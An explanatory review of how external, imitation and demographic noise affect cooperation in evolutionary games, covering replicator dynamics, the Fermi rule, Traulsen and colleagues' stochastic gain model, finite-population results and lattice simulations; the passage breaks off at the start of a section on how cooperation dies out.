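# External noise and cooperation in evolutionary games: the work of Traulsen, Perc and their successors

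## What is external noise in an evolutionary game?

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each behaviour depends on how common the others are. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in the 1970s. Traulsen and Hauert explain two interpretations of the theory in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008). In the biological interpretation, genes fix an individual's strategy and successful types leave more offspring. In the cultural interpretation, individuals copy those who do better than themselves. Neither interpretation requires anyone to reason about the game, and both use much the same equations.

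External noise in an evolutionary game is a random disturbance that comes from outside the rule by which individuals choose whom to copy. Harvests fail, for example, or prices change, or newcomers arrive with different habits. Such disturbances matter for the best-known problem in the field, which is how cooperation survives. An individual who gives up some of its own payoff to help others does worse than one who accepts help and gives none, so a population of imitators should lose its helpers. Most models that reach this conclusion treat payoffs and surroundings as fixed. Some of the research on external noise has found that a moderate amount helps cooperators, or raises a population's earnings, more than either no noise or a great deal of it.

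### The prisoner's dilemma and the replicator equation

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. With the standard numbers, the first player earns:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

A defector gets a higher payoff than a cooperator whatever the other player does, earning 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Yet two defectors earn only 1 each, while two cooperators earn 3 each. Any payoffs with the same ranking (from highest to lowest, exploiting a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and being exploited) produce the same conflict.

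Now let a very large population play this game, with everyone equally likely to meet everyone else. Theorists call such a population well-mixed. Let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and so earns 3x on average, while a defector earns 5x + (1 − x), which is 1 + 4x. The replicator equation makes a strategy's share grow in proportion to its payoff advantage over the population average. For two strategies it reduces to

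dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D),

where π_C and π_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. With the payoffs above the difference π_C − π_D is −(1 + x), so

dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + x).

The right-hand side is negative for every x between 0 and 1, so the share of cooperators falls from any mixed starting point. In a population split evenly, for example, cooperators earn 1.5 and defectors earn 3. The defectors' advantage shrinks as cooperators become rarer, but even the last few cooperators earn about 1 less than the defectors around them, so the share keeps falling toward zero. The population's average payoff, 1 + 3x − x², drops from 3 when everyone cooperates to 1 when no one does.

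*Imitation Dynamics with Payoff Shocks* (2014) recalls a copying rule of Karl Schlag's that leads to the same equation without births or deaths. An individual looks at one randomly chosen other and copies only if the other earns more, with a probability proportional to the difference. If a share x of the population cooperates, each cooperator draws a defector with probability 1 − x and then switches with a probability proportional to π_D − π_C. Cooperation therefore declines at a rate proportional to x(1 − x)(π_D − π_C). In a very large population, the luck of particular encounters averages out.

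### The Fermi rule

Schlag's imitators never copy anyone who earns less than they do. A more forgiving rule, which most of the work on noise uses, allows such mistakes. Player i, with payoff S_i, compares itself with player j, with payoff S_j, and copies j's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp[(S_i − S_j)/K]).

This is the Fermi rule, named after a formula in statistical physics where K stands for temperature. Here K measures imitation noise, the tendency to copy a player with a lower payoff or not to copy one with a higher payoff. In the earlier half-and-half population, a cooperator gets 1.5 and a defector gets 3. At K = 0.5, the cooperator copies the defector with a probability of about 95 percent, and the defector copies the cooperator with a probability of about 5 percent. At K = 5, the probabilities are nearly even, at about 57 and 43 percent. Many authors use the inverse, s = 1/K,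 and call it the intensity of selection. The larger s is, the more strongly payoffs affect which strategy spreads.

One might hope that sloppy copying would save the cooperators. In a large well-mixed population it does not. Szabó and Fáth (2007), in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, derived the equation that the Fermi rule produces there:

dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh[(π_C − π_D)/(2K)].

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, always has the same sign as its argument, so K affects how fast cooperation declines but cannot reverse the decline. At x = ½, cooperation falls about six times more slowly with K = 5 than with K = 0.5, but it ends at zero in both cases.

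This result holds for copying, but not for decision errors in general. Szabó and Fáth also considered players who ignore the success of others and instead compare the payoffs of their own two options, choosing between them with a formula of the same shape. Cooperation then persists at a level that rises from zero towards one half as the errors grow. With the payoffs in the table, one game per decision and the constant in the formula set to 1, about 23 percent of the population cooperates. These cooperators are players making mistakes. Imitators cannot bring cooperation back by mistake, because once nobody cooperates there is no cooperator left to copy.

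### One step in a finite population

The replicator equation assumes an endless population. In a finite one, change comes one individual at a time, and a common way to model it is the birth-death update. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*, illustrate the update with two cooperators and three defectors. Everyone plays everyone and earns an average payoff Π, which the model converts into a fitness of exp(sΠ). One individual then becomes the role model, with a probability proportional to its fitness. A second individual, picked evenly from the rest, takes over the role model's strategy. (In the biological reading the first has an offspring and the second dies to make room.)

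With the payoffs in the table, averaged over all five members as in the model, cooperators earn 1.2 and defectors 2.6. At s = 0.1, the next step adds a cooperator with a probability of 27.5 percent and removes one with a probability of 31.7 percent. Otherwise the role model and its imitator already share a strategy and nothing changes. If payoffs had no influence, the two probabilities would be 30 percent each. Selection therefore works against cooperators, but in so small a group its effect is weak compared with chance, and a run of lucky steps can make everyone a cooperator. This is called fixation, and without mutation or newcomers it ends the process.

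This kind of chance is called demographic noise, and it shrinks as the population grows. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) found that under the Fermi rule, demographic noise adds a random term of size √(x(1 − x)/N) to the equation for x, where N is the population size. In an evenly split population, the term is 0.05 for N = 100 and 0.005 for N = 10,000. Cooperators are unlikely to take over even when N is small. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, summed over all opponents, the paper's formula gives a lone cooperator among nineteen defectors about a 0.4 percent chance of taking over at s = 0.01, compared with 5 percent under no selection.

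### Where chance can enter

Imitation noise and demographic noise both arise when players copy strategies. Random variation can also affect payoffs, either separately for each player or for the whole population at once, and it can change strategy frequencies directly.

| Where chance enters | Whom it hits | Shared draws? | How long a draw lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying decision (imitation noise, K) | The individual comparing payoffs | No | One comparison |
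| Each player's payoff (individual payoff noise) | One player in one interaction | No | That interaction's payoff |
| Everyone's payoffs (common shock) | The whole population | Yes | Often one generation, sometimes longer |
| Strategy frequencies | A strategy's share in one population | Yes, within that population | An instant, though the displaced share carries over |
| Finite numbers (demographic noise) | Whoever happens to reproduce, copy or die | No | One event, though the changed count carries over |

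The column on sharing matters because noise averages out across a large group only if each member draws it separately. Suppose each of 10,000 cooperators receives an independent random addition to its payoff, with standard deviation σ. The noise in their average payoff then has a standard deviation of only σ/100. If they all receive the same addition, that figure is σ, regardless of their number. In a large well-mixed population, individual payoff noise can therefore act only through the copying of particular individuals, while a common shock can favor one strategy over another across the whole population for a generation.

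The effect of noise also depends on how long each random value lasts. In *Effects of spatial environmental noise on evolution of cooperation*, Kim, Son and Park (2026) simulated cooperators and defectors living along a line of sites, some of them empty. Each site had a quality that lowered the risk of dying there, and part of that quality was random, with standard deviation σ. When they redrew the random part at every time step, raising σ from 0 to 0.5 widened the range of conditions in which cooperators outnumbered defectors. It also widened the range in which the whole population died out, which the reported shares of cooperators don't reflect because they are averages over surviving populations only. When they drew the random part once and kept it fixed, the boundary between the two strategies hardly moved, though single runs still varied a good deal because some stretches of the line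 became permanently uninhabitable.

### One word, several meanings

"External" noise does not consistently refer to one entry in this table. Traulsen, Röhl and Schuster (2004), in *Stochastic gain in population dynamics*, used the term for random terms added directly to the strategy frequencies, in a model of two populations that learn at different speeds. Matjaž Perc, whose simulations place players on a grid where they meet only their neighbours, added the noise to payoffs instead. Later authors let a shared environment fluctuate. Wang and colleagues distinguish their population-wide shocks from demographic noise and errors in observing payoffs, which both affect individuals independently.

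The 2004 usage is the loosest. Traulsen and colleagues list immigration, imperfect mixing and players' errors as possible causes of the noise, though players' errors are hardly external in the ordinary sense. *Stochastic gain in finite populations*, a follow-up by Röhl, Traulsen and colleagues, contrasts the earlier model, "subject to external noise", with finite populations, whose dynamics are "inherently stochastic". "External" there seems to mean little more than that the modeller added the noise explicitly.

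Noise in the payoffs is multiplied by x(1 − x) in the replicator equation, where x is the share of cooperators, so it vanishes when x is 0 and cannot bring cooperators back once they are gone. Noise added to the frequencies keeps reintroducing cooperators into a population of defectors, much as immigration would, and the modeller has to stop it from driving x below 0 or above 1. Traulsen and colleagues did so with reflecting boundaries, which turn the share back whenever it reaches either limit. If cooperators persist under frequency noise, that is weaker evidence that anything favours cooperation, since the noise itself resupplies them.

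Some noise is hard to classify as external or intrinsic. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), individuals compare the payoffs they actually obtained, typically from a single interaction, instead of long-run averages. In the half-and-half population above, a cooperator who met another cooperator has 3, and a defector who met another defector has 1. A randomly chosen cooperator and defector will have these payoffs one time in four, and the cooperator then seems the better one to copy. The payoffs are random even though nothing outside the game has disturbed them. *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning* (2009) studies a related case, in which two fixed players learn from finite batches of observed play, and classifies the resulting noise as intrinsic.

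If "external" means outside the copying rule, this kind of sampling luck is external noise, because it affects the decision to copy only through the payoffs. Demographic noise is internal, because it comes from the copying events themselves when there are too few of them to average out. This classification is a convention, and it leaves open whether noise in individual payoffs has any effect that a larger K would not. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco suspected in 2006 that random variation in payoffs might amount to a higher temperature of selection.

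### Cooperation and payoff

Studies of noise also differ in whether they report the share of cooperators or the payoff earned. Within a single population playing the game in the table, the choice makes little difference, because the average payoff 1 + 3x − x² rises with x. But the two measures need not rise together when payoff means one party's earnings compared with another's.

Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, paired two learners who differed only in their intensity of selection. Each compared its current payoff with what its other option would have earned and switched according to the Fermi formula. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner with the higher intensity, and therefore less noise, defected more often and earned more than its opponent. When the researchers let the intensity evolve, it kept rising. But when both learners are very sensitive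 to payoffs, they defect in almost every round, which lowers the pair's earnings to those of mutual defection.

The same caution applies to the result that opened this line of work. Traulsen and colleagues measured the average payoff of one population minus that of the population it played against. If the first population has a share x of cooperators and the second a share y, the payoffs in the table make this difference exactly 5(y − x). With 10 percent cooperators in the first and 30 percent in the second, the first earns 1 more per game. So in their prisoner's dilemma, a population that gains from noise cooperates less than its opponents.

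## Can noise make a learning population better off?

In 2004 Traulsen and colleagues found that it can, provided the population is able to change how fast it learns. In their model two very large populations, X and Y, play a game against each other, as buyers play against sellers or attackers against defenders. Individuals meet opponents only from the other population but copy strategies only within their own. Let x be the share of X that uses one of two strategies, and y the corresponding share of Y. The shares follow a pair of coupled replicator equations with a random term added to each:

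dx/dt = η_X x(1 − x)(payoff advantage in X) + ξ_X

dy/dt = η_Y y(1 − y)(payoff advantage in Y) + ξ_Y

The payoff advantage in each population depends on what the other is doing. The learning rates η_X and η_Y set how fast each population responds to payoffs. The random terms ξ_X and ξ_Y are Gaussian white noise. Over a short time Δt, each one shifts its population's share by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ√Δt, independently of earlier shifts and of the other population. The learning rate does not multiply the noise, so slow and fast learners are disturbed equally. Reflecting boundaries keep both shares between 0 and 1.

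Population Y always learns at the rate 1. Population X adjusts its rate to its current success:

η_X = 1 − tanh(αΔΠ),

where ΔΠ is the average payoff in X minus the average payoff in Y, and α measures how sensitively X reacts to the difference. The rate always lies between 0 and 2. With α = 1, X learns at a rate of 0.24 when it is ahead by 1 and at 1.76 when it is behind by 1. A population that is winning therefore tends to stay where it is, while a losing one moves on quickly.

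The learning rate averages 1 across all combinations of x and y, weighted equally. Traulsen and colleagues required the rate to be positive and to have this average so that the basic features of the replicator equation would be kept. Y's rate is also 1, so X does not learn faster on average. X does need more information than it would for ordinary imitation, because it must respond to its opponents' average payoff as well as its own.

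### Matching pennies

Their first example was matching pennies, in which each player shows one side of a coin. The player from X wins 1 from the player from Y if the sides match and loses 1 to that player if they differ. If x and y are the shares of X and Y showing heads, the average payoff in X is (2x − 1)(2y − 1) and the average payoff in Y is the same number with the opposite sign. The average payoff in X is therefore enough to calculate the difference between the two averages.

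The only Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither population can gain by changing only its own behaviour, is x = y = ½. Without noise, and with both learning rates fixed at 1, the populations circle around this point forever. When most of Y shows heads, heads spreads in X. Once most of X shows heads, tails spreads in Y, and then in X. X wins during half of each cycle and loses during the other half, and its gains and losses cancel.

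An adjustable rate upsets the balance between X's gains and losses, because X moves slowly through the winning parts of the cycle and quickly through the losing parts. The cycles also shrink, so both populations spiral into the equilibrium, where their payoffs are zero. By then X has accumulated a positive total payoff. From random starting points, this total averages about 0.307 by the paper's formula and 0.308 ± 0.005 in its simulations, and it does not depend on α.

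Traulsen and colleagues relied on simulations for one step of that formula, but the number also follows directly from the opponent's equation. Without noise, Y obeys dy/dt = −2y(1 − y)(2x − 1), and therefore

d/dt ln[y(1 − y)] = 2(2x − 1)(2y − 1).

The right-hand side is twice the current payoff of X. If Y starts at y₀ and ends at ½, adding up over time gives X a total of

½ ln[¼ / (y₀(1 − y₀))].

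Averaged over all starting values between 0 and 1, this total is 1 − ln 2, or about 0.307. It is never negative and depends only on where the opponent began. It is 0.51 if 90 percent of Y started with heads and zero if exactly half did. The sensitivity α doesn't change the total because it affects only how long the approach to equilibrium takes. X therefore gains a fixed amount from Y's initial distance from equilibrium and gains nothing more after that.

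If both populations start at the equilibrium and there is no noise, they stay there and earn nothing. A little noise repeatedly pushes them away from it, and X gains each time they move back. Very strong noise spreads the two populations evenly over winning and losing states, so the advantage disappears. The average gain is therefore largest at an intermediate noise strength σ. Even there it is only a few ten-thousandths of a payoff unit, though the total grows in proportion to time for as long as the noise lasts.

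Traulsen and his colleagues compared the hump-shaped curve to stochastic resonance, in which a moderate amount of noise makes a weak periodic signal easier to detect. Their model has no periodic signal, so they thought the effect was closer to coherence resonance, which is also strongest at intermediate noise but needs no such signal. Perc later reported coherence resonance in games on a lattice.

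The two populations do not always spiral into equilibrium. The paper notes that in rock-paper-scissors they can settle into cycles in which they always earn the same amount. The learning rate then stays constant, so the rule has no effect.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Matching pennies has no cooperators. For the prisoner's dilemma, Traulsen and colleagues used the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 in both populations. With x and y now standing for the shares of cooperators, the equation for X is

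dx/dt = −η_X x(1 − x)(1 + y) + ξ_X,

and the equation for Y has the same form with x and y exchanged. Selection drives both shares to zero. Since a share cannot fall below zero, noise at this equilibrium can only add cooperators.

Since ΔΠ = 5(y − x), X is ahead whenever it has fewer cooperators than Y. It then learns slowly, so its share of cooperators stays low. When noise gives X more cooperators than Y, X falls behind and learns faster, and its share of cooperators falls again.

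The simulations covered 20,000 starting points and 20,000 time steps for each noise level. As σ rose from zero, the payoff difference in favour of X first grew, then shrank, and became negative when there was too much noise. The paper attributes the negative values to X learning more slowly than Y whenever x is below y, and the equation shows why this can hurt X. Defectors in X have an advantage of 1 + y, which is largest when Y has many cooperators. X is usually ahead then and therefore learns slowly, so it responds least when the incentive to defect is strongest. For very strong noise and small α, expanding the equations gives a loss to X of about 5α/(72σ²) per game.

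### A model simple enough to solve

To get a formula for the gain, the authors simplified the equations near x = y = 0. There the factors 1 − x and 1 + y are both close to 1, and the hyperbolic tangent is close to its argument. Writing α′ for 5α gives

dx/dt = −x − α′x(x − y) + ξ_X

dy/dt = −y + ξ_Y.

Y is easy to solve because it doesn't depend on X. Selection pulls y towards zero while noise spreads it out. In the long run the two balance, and the probability density p(y) satisfies

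y p + (σ²/2) dp/dy = 0.

The solution is proportional to exp(−y²/σ²) between 0 and 1, which is half of a bell curve with its peak at zero. Its mean is

⟨y⟩ = σ(1 − e^(−1/σ²)) / (√π erf(1/σ)),

where erf is the error function, which is practically 1 for small σ. In that case the mean is simply σ/√π. At σ = 0.1 noise alone keeps about 5.6 percent of Y cooperating. None of this reflects an advantage for cooperators. If the share could go below zero, the random shifts would cancel and the mean would be zero. The boundary turns the downward shifts back, and what remains is a positive average.

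Population X has the extra term −α′x(x − y). When α′ is small, x and y fluctuate almost independently with nearly the same mean, so the average of x(x − y) is close to the variance of x. The adjustable rate therefore adds, on average, a pull towards defection of about α′ times that variance. The rate rises when X has many cooperators to lose and falls when it has few, and the rises have the larger effect. Without noise the variance is zero, so the adjustable rate has no effect.

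To find out how far this lowers the mean of x, the authors replaced the fluctuating y with its average. The long-run density of x is then proportional to

exp[−x²/σ² − 2α′x³/(3σ²) + α′⟨y⟩x²/σ²].

For small α′, the change in the mean is the covariance between x and the two terms that contain α′, calculated as if x followed the original half bell curve. The averages of x, x², x³ and x⁴ under that curve are σ/√π, σ²/2, σ³/√π and 3σ⁴/4 when σ is small. The cubic term therefore shifts the mean by −α′σ²(1/2 − 2/(3π)), and the quadratic term shifts it back by α′σ²/(2π). Together they give

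⟨x⟩ − ⟨y⟩ ≈ −α′σ²[1/2 − 7/(6π)] ≈ −0.129 α′σ².

Multiplying by −5 turns this into the payoff difference:

⟨ΔΠ⟩ ≈ (5/2 − 35/(6π)) α′σ² ≈ 0.643 α′σ² for weak noise.

At the other extreme, the noise spreads both shares almost evenly between 0 and 1, and the same procedure gives

⟨ΔΠ⟩ ≈ α′/(24σ²) for strong noise.

The gain grows with the square of σ at first and later falls with the square of σ, so it must peak in between.

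Take σ = 0.1 and α′ = 0.1, which means α = 0.02. The weak-noise formula gives a gain of 0.643 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.00064 per game. In terms of behaviour, 5.64 percent of Y cooperates on average and 5.63 percent of X. The full formula gives these values at higher noise levels, again with α′ = 0.1:

| σ | Average share of cooperators in Y | Payoff gain of X per game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.6% | 0.0006 |
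| 0.5 | 28% | 0.012 |
| 1 | 42% | 0.005 |
| 2 | 48% | 0.001 |

The peak lies close to σ = 0.5. At that noise level, more than a quarter of Y cooperates, and the simplified equations, which assume that almost no one does, no longer describe a prisoner's dilemma. They also do not reproduce the losses that strong noise causes in the full game, because they leave out the factor 1 + y. The solved model explains why weak noise helps X, but the evidence for the peak in the actual prisoner's dilemma comes from the simulations.

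### Who gains, and at whose expense

X earns more than Y because it cooperates less. If X lowers its share of cooperators by a small amount δ while Y's share, y, stays the same, X's average payoff rises by δ(1 + y) and Y's falls by δ(4 − y). When cooperators are rare, about four-fifths of the payoff difference therefore comes from Y's loss, and the two populations together earn less. In the worked example, X earns about 0.00014 more per game than it would with a constant learning rate, and Y earns about 0.0005 less.

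Without noise, everyone defects and each population earns 1 per game. With σ = 0.1, each earns about 1.17, because the disturbances keep putting a few cooperators into both populations. This improvement from the noise itself is about 250 times the stochastic gain, and it requires no adjustable learning rate. Noise in the payoffs would not have this effect, because it cannot bring cooperators back.

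The 2004 result shows that, in the prisoner's dilemma, a population can use noise to do better than its opponents by dropping cooperators faster when it has more of them. It does not show that noise promotes cooperation.

The population could also have done so by always learning faster. In the simplified model, a population with a constant learning rate η has an average cooperator share of σ/√(πη). At σ = 0.1, a learning rate permanently 1 percent higher than the opponent's yields a gain of 0.0014, more than twice the gain from the adjustable rate with α′ = 0.1. A rate permanently about half a percent higher than the opponent's would match the gain from the adjustable rate.

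In *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) studied pairs of populations that evolve at permanently different rates because they differ in generation time, mutation rate, population size or strength of selection. In a game with the same structure as matching pennies, they found that evolving faster by any of these means helps in the long run when mutations are rare. In some games where both populations benefit from coordinating but prefer different arrangements, evolving more slowly can be an advantage, which Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann had called the Red King effect. Weaker selection produced this effect in the long run, whereas generation time and mutation rate had no influence. Under the rule of Traulsen and colleagues, by contrast, the rate changes with the current state of the game.

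### An equation for demographic noise

In the 2004 model, the modeller chooses the size of the external noise, whereas the copying rule and the number of individuals determine the size of demographic noise. In *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005) worked out how to add demographic noise to the replicator equation.

They started from single copying events. Let T⁺ be the probability that the next event adds one individual with a given strategy, and T⁻ the probability that it removes one. Each event changes the strategy's share x by 1/N at most. If one unit of time contains N events, the share changes on average by T⁺ − T⁻, and the variance of the change is close to (T⁺ + T⁻)/N. For a large population this gives

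dx/dt = T⁺ − T⁻ + √[(T⁺ + T⁻)/N] ξ,

where ξ is Gaussian white noise of unit strength. The random term shrinks with the square root of N, and in an infinite population only the replicator equation remains.

The two probabilities depend on how individuals copy. One possibility is what the authors call the local update rule. A randomly chosen individual looks at another and adopts its strategy with probability

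½ + (s/2)(π_other − π_own)/Δπ_max,

where Δπ_max is the largest payoff difference the game allows and the intensity of selection s lies between 0 and 1. This is a straight-line relative of the Fermi rule. Here T⁺ + T⁻ is exactly x(1 − x), so the equation becomes

dx/dt = (s/Δπ_max) x(1 − x)(π₁ − π₂) + √[x(1 − x)/N] ξ,

where π₁ and π₂ are the average payoffs of the two strategies.

The payoffs appear only in the first term. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert pointed out in *Stochastic differential equations for evolutionary dynamics with demographic noise and mutations* (2012) that this holds for every rule, such as the Fermi rule, that compares two individuals and in which the probability that one copies the other and the probability of the reverse add up to a constant. Under these rules, the size of demographic noise depends on the composition of the population and on N, but not on the game.

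It does not hold for the Moran process, the birth-death update in which individuals reproduce in proportion to their fitness. In the 2005 version, fitness is 1 − s + sπ, a mix of a fixed baseline and the payoff π. As the population size N grows, the Moran process leads to a replicator equation with its right-hand side divided by the population's average fitness.

Traulsen and colleagues checked the equation against direct simulations of a prisoner's dilemma that began with 10 percent defectors. The equation matched the simulations very well for both copying rules, and the deviations from the corresponding replicator equations shrank in proportion to 1/N.

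Unlike the additive noise of 2004, this noise vanishes when x is 0 or 1, so a strategy that has died out does not return. The 2005 paper calls additive noise "problematic because of the boundaries" and cites the 2004 paper, by the same first author, as an example.

Demographic noise also changes matching pennies. The endless cycles exist only in an infinite population. With the local update rule and any finite N, the populations drift outwards on average until one of them loses a strategy, although the drift weakens as 1/N. With the Moran process, populations below a critical size drift outwards, while larger ones drift towards the equilibrium.

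### The gain in finite populations

Röhl and colleagues asked in 2008 whether a population could profit from demographic noise in the way the 2004 model profits from external noise. The submitted text of their paper forms part of the dissertation of Röhl (2007), *Statistical Mechanics of Evolutionary Dynamics*. Two populations of N individuals each play matching pennies. Population Y has a learning rate of ½, and population X has

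η_X = ½[1 − tanh(αΔΠ)].

With the local update rule, X follows

dx/dt = η_X (s/Δπ_max) x(1 − x)(π₁ − π₂) + √[η_X x(1 − x)/N] ξ.

The learning rate now affects the noise as well. An individual that rarely reconsiders its strategy also makes fewer random switches, so a population that is ahead is less exposed to chance than one that is behind. In the 2004 model, the noise was the same whether a population was ahead or behind.

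In populations of 100, X earned more than Y over most of the range of s, and the difference grew as α increased from 0.1 to 10. With α = 0 the populations are identical, so they earned the same. The gain was again small, less than 0.05 in a game where the stakes are 1.

The gain was largest at an intermediate intensity of selection, s. When s is close to zero, payoffs hardly influence who copies whom, so changing the speed of copying helps little. For low s and small N, the adaptive population did slightly worse than its opponent. When s is large, selection usually keeps the populations near x = y = ½, where both earn the same. The role of s is similar to that of σ in the earlier model, but reversed, because a larger s reduces the effect of chance.

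Röhl and colleagues also compared populations of 100, 500 and 2,000 at α = 1. Before scaling by the learning rate, the noise term at x = ½ is 0.05, 0.022 and 0.011 respectively. The gain fell as N rose, and it goes to zero in the limit of an infinite population. This agrees with the noise-free result for matching pennies, where X collects a fixed sum on its way to equilibrium, so its average gain goes to zero as the run gets longer.

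The results were similar when both populations used the Moran process, for which s must stay below 0.5 so that fitness remains positive. For N = 100 and s = 0.35, the populations divided their time symmetrically between states that favour X and states that favour Y when α = 0. At α = 1, they spent more time in states that favour X. At α = 10, X corrected its position so strongly that the populations seldom reached states with a large payoff difference in either direction, and the gain was smaller than at α = 1. Too much sensitivity therefore reduces the gain, as too much external noise did.

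Each simulation run ended at a set time or as soon as one population lost one of its two strategies, a loss that is permanent without mutation. If X lost tails, selection in Y would favour tails, and X would lose every game once tails had taken over in Y. If Y lost a strategy first, X would probably end up winning every game. The reported average gain covers only the period before either population loses a strategy, so it is weak evidence of which would be ahead in the very long run.

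### When the copying rules differ

Röhl and his co-authors then fixed the learning rate at ½ in both populations, but had X use the Moran process and Y the local update rule. With 500 or 1,000 individuals in each population, X earned more than Y at every intensity of selection they examined. Its lead widened as s increased and was smaller in the larger populations.

They explained this by the division by average fitness in the Moran process, which acts like a built-in adjustable rate. At s = 0.4, a population with an average payoff of +0.5 has an average fitness of 0.8, and one with an average payoff of −0.5 has an average fitness of 0.4. A strategy with the same payoff advantage therefore spreads twice as fast in the losing population as in the winning one.

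The dissertation's second reason is that the Moran process uses more information. An individual following the local rule needs to know only one other individual's payoff. In the Moran process, an individual's chance of reproducing depends on how its fitness compares with everyone else's. Traulsen and colleagues had already called this need for global knowledge a very strong requirement. In biology, competition for space or food may impose the comparison automatically, but human imitators would have to collect the information.

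However, the contest does not isolate the effect of the adjustable rate. When both populations have an average payoff of zero, selection in the Moran population is stronger than under the local rule by a factor of 1/(1 − s), or 1.67 at s = 0.4, while the noise is equally large. Veller and colleagues found that stronger selection alone is an advantage in this type of game, so part of the Moran population's lead may come from stronger selection rather than from the adjustable rate. A fairer test would adjust s in one population until the two responded equally strongly at the equilibrium. Röhl and colleagues did match the rules for very small s, but the Moran population's lead was greatest at large s, where the two rules differ most.

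The authors suggested that if groups also compete with one another, groups with a more successful copying rule might spread. Their simulations include only the two populations, with no competition between groups.

### Back to the prisoner's dilemma

All of the finite-population results on the gain come from matching pennies. The prisoner's dilemma would behave differently, because its equilibrium lies at x = y = 0, where demographic noise vanishes. Once both populations consist entirely of defectors, cooperators cannot return, so an adjustable learning rate can't produce a gain. In the 2004 model, the gain persisted in the prisoner's dilemma only because the additive noise kept supplying cooperators.

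Mutation can supply cooperators in a finite population. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2006), in *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations*, calculated how much time a single population spends at each level of cooperation. When the mutation rate is below roughly 1/(N + 2), which is about 1 percent for N = 100, the population usually consists of one type. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is most often all defectors and less often all cooperators. Above that rate, mutation keeps both types present and the most common state is a mixture. Cooperators survive in that mixture because mutation replaces them, much as the additive noise did.

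The shape of the fluctuations differs too. Claussen and Traulsen (2004), in *Non-Gaussian fluctuations arising from finite populations*, calculated this shape exactly for the Moran process. To keep the population from staying with one strategy forever, they allowed mutation only when everyone had the same strategy. All other variation came from the finite number of individuals. They used the form exp(−b d^γ) to describe how quickly the probability of a state falls with its distance d from the most likely state. A bell curve has γ = 2, and a smaller γ makes large deviations more likely.

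For N = 100 they obtained the following exponents:

| Game | Exponent γ |
|---|---|
| Rarer strategy always earns more | 2.06 |
| One strategy has a constant advantage | 0.87 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 | 0.63 |

In the game that rewards the rarer strategy, the population stays near an even split and its fluctuations roughly follow a bell curve. In the prisoner's dilemma, the most likely state is at the boundary and the distribution has a very different shape. As the population size N grew, the spread relative to N shrank at different rates, from N^(−1/2) in the game that rewards rarity to N^(−3/2) in the prisoner's dilemma. No single value of σ/√N can therefore represent finite-size fluctuations across games.

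This is consistent with the Gaussian ξ in the equation for demographic noise, which describes individual small steps. The steps can follow a bell curve even though the long-run distribution does not, because both the pull of selection and the size of the steps change with x. The solved model of 2004 produced a half bell curve, with γ = 2, because it assumed steps of constant size and a pull proportional to x. Under that curve, with σ = 0.1, the share of cooperators exceeds 30 percent only about 0.002 percent of the time. The coefficient 0.643 in the weak-noise formula depends on the same curve, so it would not carry over to a finite population.

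## Can noisy payoffs rescue cooperators on a lattice?

Payoff noise, unlike the frequency noise of the 2004 model, cannot bring back cooperators who have died out. Under noisy payoffs, cooperators survive only if other players copy them. In simulations published in 2006, Matjaž Perc found that they can survive this way on a square lattice, a grid on which each player meets and copies only its four nearest neighbours. A lattice protects some cooperators even when payoffs are fixed, and noise has an additional effect.

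### Why a lattice protects cooperators

Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, describe the protection for a simple form of the prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b, and a defector pays and gives nothing. After rescaling, the first player earns:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | −r |
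| **Defect** | 1 + r | 0 |

The temptation, r = c/(b − c), is both what a player gains by exploiting a cooperator and what a cooperator loses by meeting a defector. In a large well-mixed population, cooperators die out whenever r is above zero.

Each player on the lattice adds up its payoffs from four games. A lone cooperator among defectors earns −4r while each of its neighbours earns 1 + r, so it soon switches to defection. In a two-by-two block of cooperators, each member has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2 − 2r. Each defector along the sides of the block has only one cooperating neighbour and earns 1 + r. For small r, the cooperators in the block earn more than the defectors next to them, which tend to copy them.

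More generally, take a cooperator with m cooperating neighbours next to a defector with n. The cooperator's payoff minus the defector's is

(m − n)(1 + r) − 4r.

Along a straight front between a large cluster of cooperators and a region of defectors, m is 3 and n is 1, so the cooperators earn much more. But fronts do not stay straight, because individual players on them switch strategy. A defector on the front who switches to cooperation has only one cooperating neighbor, the one behind it, and earns 1 − 3r. The defectors on either side of it now have two cooperating neighbors each and earn 2 + 2r. The new cooperator will probably switch back unless those defectors switch first, so clusters constantly grow and shrink.

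Hauert and Szabó used the Fermi rule with K = 0.1. At that level of imitation noise, a difference of one cooperating neighbour almost always decides the comparison, so a small temptation r matters almost only in near-ties, where m equals n and the defector is ahead by 4r. At r = 0.02, the cooperator in such a pair copies the defector with probability 69 percent, and the defector copies the cooperator with probability 31 percent.

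In Hauert and Szabó's simulations, cooperators survived up to r = 0.02112 and vanished above it. The lattices had between 160,000 and a million players, and the results were averaged over 10,000 to a million rounds, with each player getting on average one chance per round to switch. Reliable values for the threshold come from simulation, because an approximation that tracks only pairs of neighbours cannot describe small clusters properly and puts the threshold at 0.290, nearly 14 times the simulated value.

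### How cooperation dies out

Just below the threshold r_c, the share of cooperators x follows a power law:

x ∝ (r_c − r)^β.

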